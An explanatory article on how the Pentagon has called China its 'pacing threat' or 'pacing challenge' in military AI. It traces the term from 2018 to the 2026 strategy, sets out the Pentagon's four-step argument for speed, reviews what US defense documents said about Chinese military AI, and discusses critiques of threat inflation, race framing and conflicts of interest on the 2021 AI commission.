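# China as the Pentagon's pacing threat in military AI, and the critiques of the arms-race framing

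## The terms and the argument in outline

Since 2018, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) has presented China's military use of artificial intelligence (AI) as a threat to American military advantage and a reason for the United States to adopt AI faster. Its officials call China the "pacing threat" or the "pacing challenge", meaning the rival against which the US military measures its forces and plans. Several scholars have replied that the officials overstate what China can do, count commercial AI as military power, and encourage militaries to neglect safety.

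The department's recent documents use the name "Department of War." An executive order of September 2025 authorized it as a secondary title, according to EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service.

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. PLA writers use the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI is part of weapons, command, targeting and logistics. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing on civilian firms, universities and technology for military purposes.

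### What militaries use AI for

Armed forces are working on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, but the term "military AI" also covers many other uses. Image-recognition software marks vehicles or buildings in drone and satellite pictures for an analyst to look at. Maintenance crews use AI to predict which engine parts are about to fail. Cyber units use it to find intruders in their own networks and weaknesses in other people's, and drones use it to navigate when jamming cuts the link to the operator. Decision-support tools combine reports from many sources and suggest to commanders what to do next.

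One example is a US Army experiment in August and September 2020, which Shigeo Kikuchi of NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, described in a 2021 commentary. AI processed data from satellites, a drone and ground sensors, and a long-range gun that the Army had developed from an existing howitzer then fired based on the result. By using AI to handle the information, the Army could shorten the time between seeing a target and hitting it.

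By 2026 the range was wider still. In the AI strategy the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects". One is a competition to find new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled forces. Another develops AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it. Three others cover combat simulation, deterrence, and the use of intelligence about foreign technology to design weapons quickly. The last two are office projects. One gives the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial AI models, and the other automates administrative work. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano mention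 plans to run commercial language models such as Grok on both classified and unclassified networks.

"AI adoption" therefore includes both a clerk who drafts a memo with a chatbot and an officer who picks targets with an AI agent. The risks of going too fast differ between the two, but general statements about speed tend not to distinguish them.

### "Pacing threat" and "pacing challenge"

"Pacing threat" is a defense planning term for the opponent that planners assume the United States would have to fight. They use that assumption to work out which weapons and units the military needs and where to station them. "Pacing" here means setting the speed for somebody else. Kikuchi noted that Japanese translators had often taken the term to mean a danger that draws steadily nearer, and considered this a misreading. In Kikuchi's view, the nearest older term is something like "hypothetical enemy".

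Planners choose the pacing threat mainly by military capability. Building a military takes years and a government's intentions can change overnight, so a planner who waits for signs of hostile intent will probably start too late. Naming a country the pacing threat therefore does not mean declaring it an enemy or predicting a war with it.

The term also has a narrower, technical use. Kikuchi cited a 1999 study in which the Joint Staff, which serves the most senior US officers, concluded that the Navy would need 18 Virginia-class attack submarines by 2015 because of a "technologically pacing threat". That threat was a single class of Russian submarine, the Akula.

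In late 2018, the Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC) used Russia, not China, as the pacing threat in *The U.S. Army in Multi-Domain Operations, 2028*, which set out how the Army meant to fight over the next decade. TRADOC judged that the Russian and Chinese militaries operated similarly enough for one to stand in for both, and expected China to take over the role later. In June 2020, the Marine Corps commandant, General David Berger, said China's mainly maritime threat set the pace for the Marines. The choice of a pacing threat can decide which units a service keeps. The Marine Corps, for example, was giving up all its tank companies, cutting infantry and howitzer units, and investing in anti-ship missiles.

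Mark Esper, defense secretary in the first Trump administration, extended the label to the whole department. In *Advancing a Free and Open Indo-Pacific*, a speech given in Honolulu on August 26, 2020, he said he had told the services to make China "the pacing threat in all of our schools, our programs, and our training" (Esper, 2020). He had also directed the National Defense University to devote half its coursework to China. The speech mentioned AI only briefly, alongside hypersonic weapons and 5G, as a technology the department was prioritizing.

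The label stayed in use after the change of administration. Lloyd Austin, Joe Biden's nominee for defense secretary, used it at his confirmation hearing in January 2021. In the hearing transcript, *To Conduct a Confirmation Hearing on the Expected Nomination* (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2021), Senator Josh Hawley asks whether there are pacing threats besides China. Austin answers, "It is the pacing threat," and later adds that Russia can still do a great deal of damage but is in decline.

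Ten months later, the Pentagon was trying to soften the word "threat". Its press secretary, John Kirby, told reporters on November 17, 2021 that the department saw China as a pacing challenge and not a pacing threat, and that competition did not have to mean conflict (Vergun, 2021, *China Remains 'Pacing Challenge' for U.S., Pentagon Press Secretary Says*). In a December speech, Austin also called China the "pacing challenge", but said it was "not 10-feet tall" and that Americans should meet it without panic (Garamone, 2021, *Austin Tells Reagan Forum How U.S. Will Take on Challenge of China*).

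The distinction did not hold for long, even inside the Pentagon's own news service. Shortly before the 2022 National Defense Strategy came out, Garamone, in *Defense Official Says Indo-Pacific Is the Priority Theater*, used both phrases for China in a single article. The official in question, Ely Ratner, added a third expression: Taiwan was "the pacing scenario". The benchmark had become a particular war as well as a particular rival. In the 2022 strategy itself the Biden administration settled on "overall pacing challenge", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Defense Strategy Prioritizes Western Hemisphere. Where Does that Leave the Pacific?*

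Carlson, Bouffard and Burke (2024), in the *Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs*, found that officials had used "pacing challenge" and "pacing threat" interchangeably and without any codified definition. In the working definitions they proposed, a pacing challenge is an adversary that poses a long-term risk to American influence and power, and a pacing threat is a more immediate and more consequential military danger. They reserved "acute threat" for something urgent and severe, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

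These definitions do not quite match the planners' usage that Kikuchi described, in which it makes no difference whether China is called a "threat" or a "challenge", and how soon the danger will arrive is a separate matter. The difference could matter for AI, because the Pentagon has more time to test what it buys if China is a long-term challenge than if it is an immediate threat. Officials who switch between the two words leave unclear how soon they expect the danger, and much of the argument for speed depends on that timing.

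The label has also been useful in budget fights. Kikuchi read the emphasis on China partly as a way to argue for spending on modernization, which competes for money with force size and current readiness. Andrew Latham, a political scientist at Macalester College, wrote in Asia Times in October 2025 that the label gives commanders and contractors a standard for judging every dollar spent. But Latham added that a military that plans around one rival may neglect other adversaries, and that planning for 2035 may leave it short of what it needs now.

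### The Pentagon's argument in four steps

Officials have made the case for faster adoption in pieces, in speeches, hearings and strategy papers. Put together, it runs like this:

1. China is investing heavily in AI for its armed forces.
2. Whichever military adopts AI first gains a lasting advantage.
3. Delay therefore costs more than error.
4. So the United States must adopt military AI faster.

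The worry behind the first step is older than talk of AI. In June 2015 Bob Work, then deputy defense secretary, warned that America's lead in military technology was "steadily eroding" as China and Russia developed new weapons. The Chinese programs that Pellerin (2015) reported from the speech, in *Work: Institute to Help U.S. Meet China Aerospace Challenge*, included stealth aircraft, missiles and electronic warfare, but not AI. In 2018 General Mark Milley, then the Army's chief of staff, named AI first among the emerging technologies in a foreword to the TRADOC concept, and wrote that Russia and China were combining such technologies with their study of how wars are fought. Austin also put AI first when a senator asked how the United States should prepare for China.

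For the second step, Milley made a historical comparison, saying the new technologies might change battlefields more than anything since machine guns, tanks and aviation. The comparison fairly conveys how much could be at stake, but it is a weaker argument for being first, because Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916 and Germany made far better use of them in 1940.

Hegseth makes a slightly different argument in the Department of War strategy. He wrote that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future ...", and he wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. Such a deadline makes most sense if an advantage fades quickly and the military has to keep renewing it. That is a reason to be able to update fast, but it doesn't clearly imply that whoever moves first stays ahead. People often use the word "race" for both ideas.

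The third step is Hegseth's claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means how well a system's behavior matches what people intend. Hegseth told the department to accept this ranking but gave no estimate of either risk. There is still a serious case for it. Austin had told the Senate Armed Services Committee that against an opponent like China or Russia, American forces would need to understand the battlefield, decide and act much faster. If that is right, a force that waits for a nearly faultless system could lose to one that fields a good system in time.

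The fourth step turns the argument into orders. Hegseth set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not in statute. He listed test and evaluation among the areas to clear of "blockers". These are the checks, done before and after a military system is fielded, to show that it works and fails safely. In a speech that month he said that barriers in these areas now counted as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

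Hegseth did not name China in the unclassified text of the strategy, but wrote of "adversaries" and "the enemy". Two weeks later, in the Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), the administration promised to deter China "through strength, not confrontation", a softer tone than its predecessors used. The last three steps of the argument evidently don't require a named rival. China adds a reason to hurry, because an American delay is more damaging the more capable the PLA is with AI and the sooner it will be ready.

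### Where the critics object

Critics who think officials have exaggerated Chinese capability dispute the first step. They accuse the Pentagon of threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the available evidence supports. Plans and spending can be poor evidence of what a military has, because they reflect what it wants. Defenders reply, in keeping with the logic of the pacing threat, that forces take years to build, so planners have to prepare for what China may be able to do by the time American programs deliver. This is a reasonable case for forecasting China's future capability, but it doesn't justify claims about what China can do now.

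The charge that officials have conflated commercial and military AI concerns both the evidence for the first step and how that step leads to the second. AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the economy like electricity, and a country may have excellent AI companies but an army that makes little use of them. On this view, the strength of Chinese firms' models proves little about the PLA. Senator Marsha Blackburn put the opposite view to Austin at the 2021 hearing, saying that nobody knew exactly where China's economic sector ended and its military sector began. Military-civil fusion exists to blur that line. Hegseth's plan also depends on turning American commercial strength into military strength within weeks, so it would be odd for the Pentagon to assume that China could not do something similar, though how well either country manages it is a matter of evidence.

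Other critics object to the race framing, which describes AI competition as a race or arms race that one side wins and the other loses. Hegseth used both terms. Security scholars define "arms race" more strictly, and whether the AI rivalry meets that definition is a separate question. The practical worry is that Chinese planners can reason through the same four steps with the countries reversed. Each side then treats the other's acceleration as evidence for the first step. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to become safer make another less safe, and the other responds in kind.

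The safety critique challenges the third and fourth steps. Its proponents argue that the comparison of delay with error leaves out some of the harm that errors do. A targeting tool that misidentifies a convoy can kill the wrong people, and in a crisis between nuclear powers it might start a fight that neither government wanted. Errors also slow adoption, since officers who have seen a system fail may stop using it. But testing can go on for years without making a system much safer, and soldiers may die for lack of a useful tool. Whether delay or error is the greater risk probably depends on the use. An agent that helps run a kill chain needs more testing than a language model that summarizes personnel files, and Hegseth's ranking of the risks does not distinguish between them.

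## What US defense documents said about China's military AI

The Pentagon's argument starts from the claim that China is investing heavily in AI for its armed forces, but the department's own publications contain fewer facts about this than one might expect. In four strategies between 2018 and 2026, the Pentagon wrote at length about China and to some extent about AI, but it never described a Chinese military AI system or stated how much China spends on them. Its annual reports to Congress on the Chinese military have gone further, though mainly by describing what Chinese planners hope to build.

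The Department of Defense published the earliest of the four documents, the *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy*, in January 2018. The public summary of its first AI strategy has 2018 in its title but came out in February 2019. The *2022 National Defense Strategy* followed in October 2022, and the Department of War published the next defense strategy in January 2026.

| Document | Rivals named | Is the US ahead or behind? | Chinese military AI cited | Evidence offered |
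|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 defense strategy | China and Russia, jointly the "principal priorities" | Ahead, but its advantage is "eroding" | None | None on AI; on China generally, its conduct in the South China Sea and toward its neighbors |
| 2018 AI strategy | China and Russia | Ahead, but its advantages are under threat | "Significant investments", with no system named | None |
| 2022 defense strategy | China as "pacing challenge", Russia as "acute threat" | Ahead, but its ability to deter could erode | None | None on AI; on China generally, a list of growing capabilities in space, cyber and other areas |
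| 2026 defense strategy | China, ranked after defense of the US homeland; then Russia, Iran and North Korea | Ahead, with China the second most powerful country | None | None on AI; on China generally, the size and speed of its military buildup |

### China and Russia as a pair

The Department of Defense declared in its 2018 defense strategy that competition between states had replaced terrorism as its main concern. It ranked neither China nor Russia above the other. It cited China's military construction in the South China Sea and its economic pressure on neighboring countries. It also said Beijing had a long-term plan to dominate the Indo-Pacific and then displace the United States as the leading world power.

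The summary mentions AI twice, but neither time as a Chinese capability. One passage lists it with robotics, hypersonics and biotechnology among the technologies the Pentagon expected to decide future wars. In the other, the department promised to invest broadly in AI and make quick use of commercial breakthroughs.

The Pentagon's worry about technology in 2018 was more general. It reasoned that because companies would develop much of the new technology, other states and even non-state groups would be able to obtain it, which might erode America's accustomed superiority in conventional forces. This argument is sensible and requires no secret knowledge of Chinese programs. But it applies to any country that can buy or copy commercial software, so it isn't evidence that China in particular was doing well.

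Of these strategies, the AI strategy makes the most direct claim about Chinese military AI. The Department of Defense wrote that other nations, "particularly China and Russia," were making significant investments in AI for military purposes. These investments "threaten to erode our technological and operational advantages" and could destabilize the international order. The wording implies that the Pentagon considered the United States still ahead. It bases the threat on investment rather than on any AI that Chinese forces were said to be using.

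The department added that some of the Chinese and Russian applications raised questions about international norms and human rights. It did not say which ones. If it meant domestic surveillance, as seems likely for China, the concern is a serious human rights issue but has little bearing on who would win a battle.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020), written for members of Congress, was more specific. It cited the Chinese government's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its analysts judged that China was mainly trying to use AI to make faster and better-informed decisions, and was also developing a variety of autonomous military vehicles. They also reported that the Pentagon's unclassified investment in AI, including autonomy, had grown from just over $600 million in fiscal year 2016 to $2.5 billion in fiscal year 2021. The AI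 strategy gives no equivalent figure for the Chinese and Russian investments it calls "significant."

### The costs of failing to adopt AI

The AI strategy also lists what would happen if the United States failed to adopt AI. American forces would be left with "legacy systems irrelevant to the defense of our people", and alliances would lose cohesion. Americans would lose access to markets and, with it, some of their prosperity. Societies built on individual freedom would face growing challenges.

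Most of this list comes almost word for word from the defense strategy published a year earlier, in January 2018, which did not tie these consequences specifically to AI. In that strategy, the Department of Defense predicted weaker alliances and lost markets if the United States failed to meet its defense objectives as a whole, and irrelevant legacy systems if Congress did not provide steady military funding. The AI strategy attributed the same consequences to a failure to adopt AI, and added the item about free societies.

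The list could be true even though it was borrowed. A military with little AI might well do badly against an equal opponent that used it skillfully, and if it lost a major war, its country could lose allies and markets. The drafters left out these steps, though they may have had a classified analysis to support them. The public text, at least, presents the consequences of failing at defense in general as the consequences of not adopting AI, which makes the case for AI look stronger than the Pentagon had shown it to be.

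Press coverage went further. Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* reported that the Pentagon had cast Chinese development of intelligent weapons as an existential threat to the international order. The Pentagon had written about investments by both China and Russia, but the reporter added the word "existential" and left Russia out of the sentence.

Axios was probably right about the intended audience, though. It thought the strategy was well suited to making tech workers less wary, and the Pentagon needed technology companies, some of which were reluctant to work with it on ethical grounds. Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organization, told Axios that working with such companies was essential to the strategy, and that the Pentagon was taking a strong stance that AI has virtuous uses in war. This helps explain why the Department of Defense put commitments on safety next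 to its warnings about China. It promised to lead in military ethics and AI safety, pioneer testing methods, and share its safety procedures with other countries. It also acknowledged that new technology brings "new forms of brittleness and error" into complicated work. Charlotte Stanton of the Carnegie Endowment saw a tension between the slow development of ethical principles and the rapid experimentation the strategy also called for.

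### What officials said about a race

Neither of the 2018 summaries describes an AI arms race, and some of the officials responsible for the technology were wary of the idea. Michael Griffin, then under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said in 2018 that there might be an AI arms race but that the United States was not yet in it. He also said that America's adversaries understood the uses of machine learning and that it was time the United States did too. His remark about the race was a denial that a two-sided race was under way, but it can also be read as a complaint that the Pentagon had not joined one.

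The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 to get AI to its forces faster, had reason to keep up a sense of urgency. Its first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, told reporters in August 2019 that he did not want a future in which potential adversaries had a fully AI-enabled force and the United States did not. His warning described a possible future without specifying how far China had got.

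At a press briefing in July 2020, Nand Mulchandani, the center's acting director after Shanahan retired, rejected the idea that the American military was behind China in AI. He granted that China led in some uses, such as facial recognition for surveilling its population and text analysis for censorship. He said American laws and the Constitution limited such uses at home, and that the United States was leading in the national security applications he thought mattered most.

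Mulchandani was running the office he spoke for, so it would have been awkward for him to report that it was losing. But his answer is more useful than most of the official texts because he distinguished between uses of AI. China can be ahead in surveillance and behind in military decision support, and a general statement about who leads in "AI" hides that difference. Less than a year later, the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created as an advisory body, warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. Its forecast was about the whole field, so it does not directly contradict Mulchandani.

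### China singled out

By 2022 the Pentagon had stopped treating China and Russia as equal rivals and ranked China first. Lloyd Austin told reporters in October that Russia was a dangerous but secondary concern, and Air & Space Forces Magazine (2022) counted the naming of China as the main threat among the biggest changes from 2018. Austin said that officials had chosen the word "acute" for Russia carefully, because it could not systemically challenge the United States over the long term. The Pentagon put China first even though Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had started the largest European war since 1945. The invasion had forced the administration to delay and rewrite the strategy, according to *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers* (2026), an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

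In the strategy, the Department of Defense gave as its reasons China's coercive behavior, its stated intentions, and the modernization of "nearly every aspect of the PLA". It wrote that the PLA was quickly improving and combining its space, counterspace, cyber, electronic and information warfare capabilities, and was expanding its nuclear forces. The department did not list AI, though AI might play a part in several of these areas.

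The passages that mention AI do not link it to China. The Pentagon listed AI among the new technologies that could change combat and disrupt American supply chains, without saying who might use it. It also promised to be a "fast-follower" in AI and other fields where commercial demand was already driving development. It meant that it would let companies lead and then adopt what they made, not that it was trailing China.

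The Department of Defense warned in the 2022 strategy that a competitor might modernize at a different rate than expected, and that "threat assessments may prove to be either over- or underestimated". It proposed to hedge by training for several contingencies and updating its intelligence. The warning is about threats in general, but it applies especially to AI, because the technology changes quickly and outsiders can see little of what an army does with it. The AI strategy has no similar warning alongside its prediction of irrelevance. The Pentagon also wrote in 2022 that conflict with China was "neither inevitable nor desirable".

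In November 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks released the *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*, which replaced the 2018 AI strategy. Its goal was "decision advantage", the ability of American commanders to understand a situation and act on it faster and better than an opponent. The requirements ranged from better battlefield awareness and faster, more resilient kill chains to supply and office work. The strategy focused heavily on data quality, because AI systems that learn from poor data perform poorly.

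The document adds very little information about Chinese military AI. The Defense Department under Hicks followed the 2022 defense strategy in treating China as the main competitor, and made its case mostly by describing what American forces would gain. Those gains may be a better reason to buy AI than a rival's spending, since a maintenance tool that finds failing engine parts is useful whatever China does, but they are a weaker reason to hurry.

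### The annual reports on Chinese military power

The Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on military and security developments involving China give more detail. In the early 2020s, they introduced American readers to the PLA's idea of intelligentized warfare. The November 2022 edition described a new PLA "core operational concept" called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare. Under this concept, a command and surveillance network would use big data and AI to find weak points in how American forces work together. Chinese forces from several services would then strike those points.

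That is much more specific than anything in the strategies, because it identifies a military task for AI and explains how the PLA might use it against the United States. But a concept is a plan for fighting, and it can guide purchases and exercises for years before troops can carry it out. The same caution would apply to an outsider judging American forces by Hegseth's AI strategy.

The December 2025 edition gives firmer evidence in other areas. Tanya Noury (2025), in *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*, reported that the Pentagon called the Chinese buildup "historic" and expected China to have nine aircraft carriers by 2035, compared with America's current 11. The Pentagon put China's stockpile of nuclear warheads in the "low 600s" at the end of 2024 and projected more than 1,000 by 2030. It also noted that China had been producing warheads more slowly than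 in previous years, a detail it would probably have left out if it only wanted to alarm readers.

AI does not feature in Noury's story, but a short news article leaves out most of a long report, so the omission is weak evidence about the report itself. Still, AI is less suited to such counting. The Congressional Research Service explained in 2020 that buying AI mostly does not produce countable objects. A military buys an algorithm and builds it into a larger system, which may look the same from outside. A satellite can photograph a carrier in dry dock, but it can't show whether the software in a command post works or whether officers trust it.

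Spending is almost as hard to establish. The Pentagon reported that China's announced defense budget rose by 5.2 percent after inflation between 2023 and 2024, and added that there was "broad consensus" that the announced figure omits some military spending. If analysts have to estimate the total, any figure for AI alone is bound to be rougher. The strategies therefore lack numbers partly because military AI is hard to measure, and not only because officials are reticent. The lack of numbers is still a reason to be cautious about strong claims that China has pulled ahead or that it has little to show.

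### The 2026 strategy and its update

Hegseth's January 2026 AI memorandum did not mention China. The Department of War's defense strategy, from the same month, discussed China at some length but mentioned AI only once, as one of the new technologies that would help American industry produce more weapons. Neither document said that the Pentagon regarded Chinese military AI as a threat.

The department described China as the most powerful state relative to the United States since the 19th century, citing a buildup whose speed, scale and quality "speak for themselves". It said China had already spent vast amounts on the PLA, often at the expense of domestic priorities, and could afford to spend more. It also promised wider contacts with the PLA to keep incidents from escalating.

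CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* (2026) compared the strategy with its predecessors. Bonny Lin and Brian Hart found that the Pentagon had stopped calling China a strategic competitor and no longer listed its coercive activities. The strategy did not mention Taiwan, and it ranked deterring China second, after the American homeland and the Western Hemisphere. It also included reassurances that American officials had previously given only in private, such as that the United States does not seek regime change. The Pentagon still planned a "denial defense" along the First Island Chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, so Lin and Hart did not conclude that it had lost interest in China. A Chinese scholar they cited similarly saw a real softening of rhetoric but no sign that Washington had relaxed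 its efforts to contain China.

The softer wording is poor evidence that American officials had become less worried. President Trump was due to visit China in the spring, and Lin and Hart thought the Pentagon probably wanted to leave him room to negotiate. A month earlier, the department's annual report on the PLA had called the buildup historic while offering nearly the same reassurance. "We do not seek to strangle, dominate, or humiliate China," the department wrote, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon’s annual report on China prioritizes ‘deterrence’ over ‘confrontation’*.

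Elbridge Colby briefed reporters on the 2018 strategy summary as a deputy assistant secretary (Garamone, *DoD Official*). Eight years later, as under secretary for policy, he presented the 2026 strategy to the Senate Armed Services Committee. He said the strategy was meant to put the president's "peace through strength" approach into practice (Colby 2026, *Statement of The Honorable Elbridge Colby*).

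In September 2026 the Pentagon sent Congress an update on how it was carrying out the National Defense Strategy. Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats*, judged that the update described the department's accomplishments more than the dangers it faced, and that it masked depleted arsenals, strategic distractions and a quiet retreat from the defense of Europe.

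### What the classified versions may add

The public strategies are short by design. Congress changed the law in 2016 to require a new kind of defense strategy, and the text the Pentagon released in January 2018 was a summary of a classified original, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). Axios reported that the public 2018 AI strategy was also a summary of a classified document. Officials wrote the classified and public versions of the 2022 defense strategy together, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases National Defense Strategy, Missile Defense, Nuclear Posture Reviews* (2022).

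Public versions shrank as a result. The defense reviews that the Pentagon published before 2018 averaged 86 pages, by CSIS's count, and the strategies since then have averaged 18. Lawmakers had hoped that officials would be franker about hard choices in a secret document. Jim Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, also worried that publications were revealing operational information, and the Biden administration kept his restrictions. Its public strategy contained no numbers except dates. The lack of public evidence about Chinese AI is therefore part of a wider lack of detail, and it doesn't show that the Pentagon has no such evidence.

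The law requires a classified strategy with an unclassified summary. KCSI's *The 2026 U.S. National Defense Strategy* (2026) treats the public 2026 text as that summary, but CSIS found it unclear whether the administration had produced anything more detailed. The one reported example of the Pentagon's secret guidance suggests that it can be blunter than the public texts. In an interim document of March 2025, officials reportedly called China the department's "sole pacing threat" and a sudden Chinese seizure of Taiwan its "sole pacing scenario". The public strategy, released ten months later, contained neither phrase.

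Defenders of the Pentagon can fairly point out that its analysts know more than they are allowed to publish, but outsiders cannot judge whether the unpublished evidence is strong or weak. Members of Congress are supposed to check it, since they can receive classified briefings. In September 2026, senators of both parties complained that a Pentagon leader had been frustratingly opaque with them about the military's priorities, according to PBS News' *Bipartisan criticism from senators about Pentagon briefing on U.S. defense strategy* (2026).

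## How competition with China was used to argue for speed

American officials and their advisers published little evidence about Chinese military AI, but they often argued that competition with China required the United States to move quickly. They made this argument in a commission report in 2021 and for a drone program in 2023. By January 2026 the reason had changed, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in a new strategy that the military had to move quickly to keep America's lead. The strategy's public text never names China.

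### Race talk in the press before 2020

Talk of an AI race is older than any of these efforts. In 2020, researchers at Georgetown University searched more than 4,000 English-language articles published between 2012 and 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the US defense site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They looked for what they called the competition frame, meaning any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors. Examples included an "arms race," a "Sputnik moment," a "battle for talent" and a rivalry between companies. They then sorted the uses by whether the writer was explaining the state of the world, motivating a change in policy or criticizing the frame itself.

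The number of articles using the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, three years before the Pentagon began to write about Chinese investment in military AI. The department therefore took up an idea that was already familiar, though its share of AI coverage had fallen.

Most writers used the arms-race framing to explain, but using it to motivate action or to critique became more common. In the United States, those who used it to motivate action came most often from the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department. Abroad, the French and Russian governments used it this way most often.

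The researchers called these findings provisional, and the sample has limits. Two of the three outlets write largely for policy readers, and Defense One prints opinion pieces, which are likely to contain more calls to action. The counts also include competition between companies, so they do not measure how much people talked about China. But the finding about who used the frame is suggestive, because the next major call for speed came from a body that Congress created and technology executives helped run.

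### The 2021 commission report

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, chaired it, and Bob Work, a former deputy defense secretary, was vice chair. The 15 commissioners approved their 756-page final report on March 1, 2021.

NSCAI's *Final Report* stated in its executive summary that China had "the might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's AI leader within a decade if trends did not change. Schmidt and Work went a little further in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, calling China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications. On the day of the vote, Schmidt said his concern was "that we are ahead but that they are catching up", according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021).

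All these statements are about AI in general. The commissioners were more cautious about military AI. They wrote that American forces could lose their technical advantage within ten years if they did not adopt AI faster. But they named no Chinese military system in the executive summary, so their evidence that China was catching up came mainly from its research, companies and spending.

The commissioners used this assessment to argue for haste in several ways. One was to claim that advances in AI "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages." If that is true, a shrinking gap is alarming, because whoever gets in front will tend to stay there. The commissioners listed this among the things "we know" and gave no evidence for it in the summary. The claim also fits poorly with their account of China. The United States had been first in much of AI, and if being first brought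 a lasting advantage, China should have found it hard to catch up. If China overcame that disadvantage through heavy spending, then being first protects a country less than the commissioners implied.

The commissioners' argument about reaction time is better. They wrote that human operators will not be able to keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missile raids without help from machines. This holds even if China is well behind, since a mediocre swarm may still move too fast for a gunner who has to pick out each drone by eye. But the argument mostly supports using AI to defend against fast attacks, and the commissioners wanted AI in every part of the military.

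Schmidt and Work also borrowed a dilemma from Henry Kissinger: leaders have the most room to act when they know the least, and have often lost it by the time they know enough. This is a fair reason not to wait for proof about the PLA. But it could equally justify spending on any technology that somebody fears, so it can't settle how much to spend on military AI or how fast.

### The 2025 target

*AI and Warfare*, the military chapter of the NSCAI report, called for the Pentagon to be "AI-ready" by 2025. This meant that members of the force would have basic digital skills and the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The commissioners recommended that the department set performance goals for AI readiness and define a network that all the services could use by the end of 2021. They also wanted senior leaders to "accept higher uncertainty and risk"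 when pursuing new technologies.

Marine Corps Times (2021) reported that the commissioners wanted the Pentagon's AI research budget to rise from about $1.5 billion a year to $8 billion by 2025. They also wanted $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by 2026. Schmidt and Work expected total federal spending to be in the hundreds of billions.

The readiness target doesn't compare the Pentagon with the PLA. For computer chips, by contrast, the commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China. For military AI they gave a ten-year warning and a four-year deadline, but they don't explain in the executive summary how the warning led to the deadline. The deadline may simply have been meant to hurry a slow department. In the chapter on warfare, they complained that the Pentagon was attempting a shift to AI "without urgency", and they linked the risk of moving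 too slowly to the spread of AI in business.

The Pentagon appears to have missed at least part of the 2025 target. A common digital infrastructure was among the first things the commissioners wanted in place by then, but in January 2026 Hegseth was still giving the services 30 days to hand over data catalogs that a departmental memorandum had required in May 2021. He also complained that too much data sat in separate databases where engineers could not reach it.

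The commissioners argued that if AI systems often fail or behave unpredictably, leaders will not adopt them, operators will not use them and Congress will not pay for them. They therefore saw testing as compatible with speed and asked for more capacity to test and evaluate AI systems. They also wanted talks with rivals about AI and crisis stability, and a public commitment that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) presented the same proposals to two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony* eleven days after the vote. They argued that testing speeds up adoption because it gives people a reason to trust the systems.

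### Who sat on the commission

According to NSCAI's list of members, congressional committees and lawmakers of both parties chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, and members of Donald Trump's first cabinet chose the other three. Four commissioners held senior posts at Oracle, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, which all sell to the government.

When reporters asked about bias at the report's release, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, replied that the commission had consulted academics and civil society groups, and that he had abstained on recommendations about the government's relations with the private sector. VentureBeat reported that Horvitz and Google's Andrew Moore both abstained on two chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest.

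These steps did not satisfy the critics. In *Playing Both Sides*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Winters (2022) argued that the companies stood to profit from the commission's recommendations. The center had sued the commission for withholding records, and a court ordered the commission to open its meetings and documents to the public. The documents the center obtained included an outside group's presentation that described AI policy as direct competition with China and argued that the United States was adopting too little AI.

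Schmidt attracted the most criticism. Fortune (2020) observed that he and some politicians appeared to be stoking fears of Chinese dominance, and that he had invested in AI startups. In a letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) wrote that Schmidt had "a clear conflict of interest" because the recommendations could send money to him and his business partners. She drew mainly on press reports, and her examples included Rebellion Defense, a company that Schmidt's venture capital firm had backed and that the Air Force had selected for up to $950 million in contracts. She asked Austin whether anyone had waived ethics rules for Schmidt.

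The watchdog group Tech Transparency Project added that Schmidt had warned policymakers about China's AI industry while seeking personal and business connections with it. This is embarrassing, although someone with such connections might also know better than most how strong the industry was.

Schmidt has a reasonable defense. Warren acknowledged that he had disclosed one of the disputed investments to the government. CNBC, in a 2022 report that Newsio republished, found no indication that he had broken ethics rules or the law. It also noted that the commission was meant to be made up of outsiders from industry. Congress could hardly have found people who understood commercial AI in 2018 without turning to the companies that built it.

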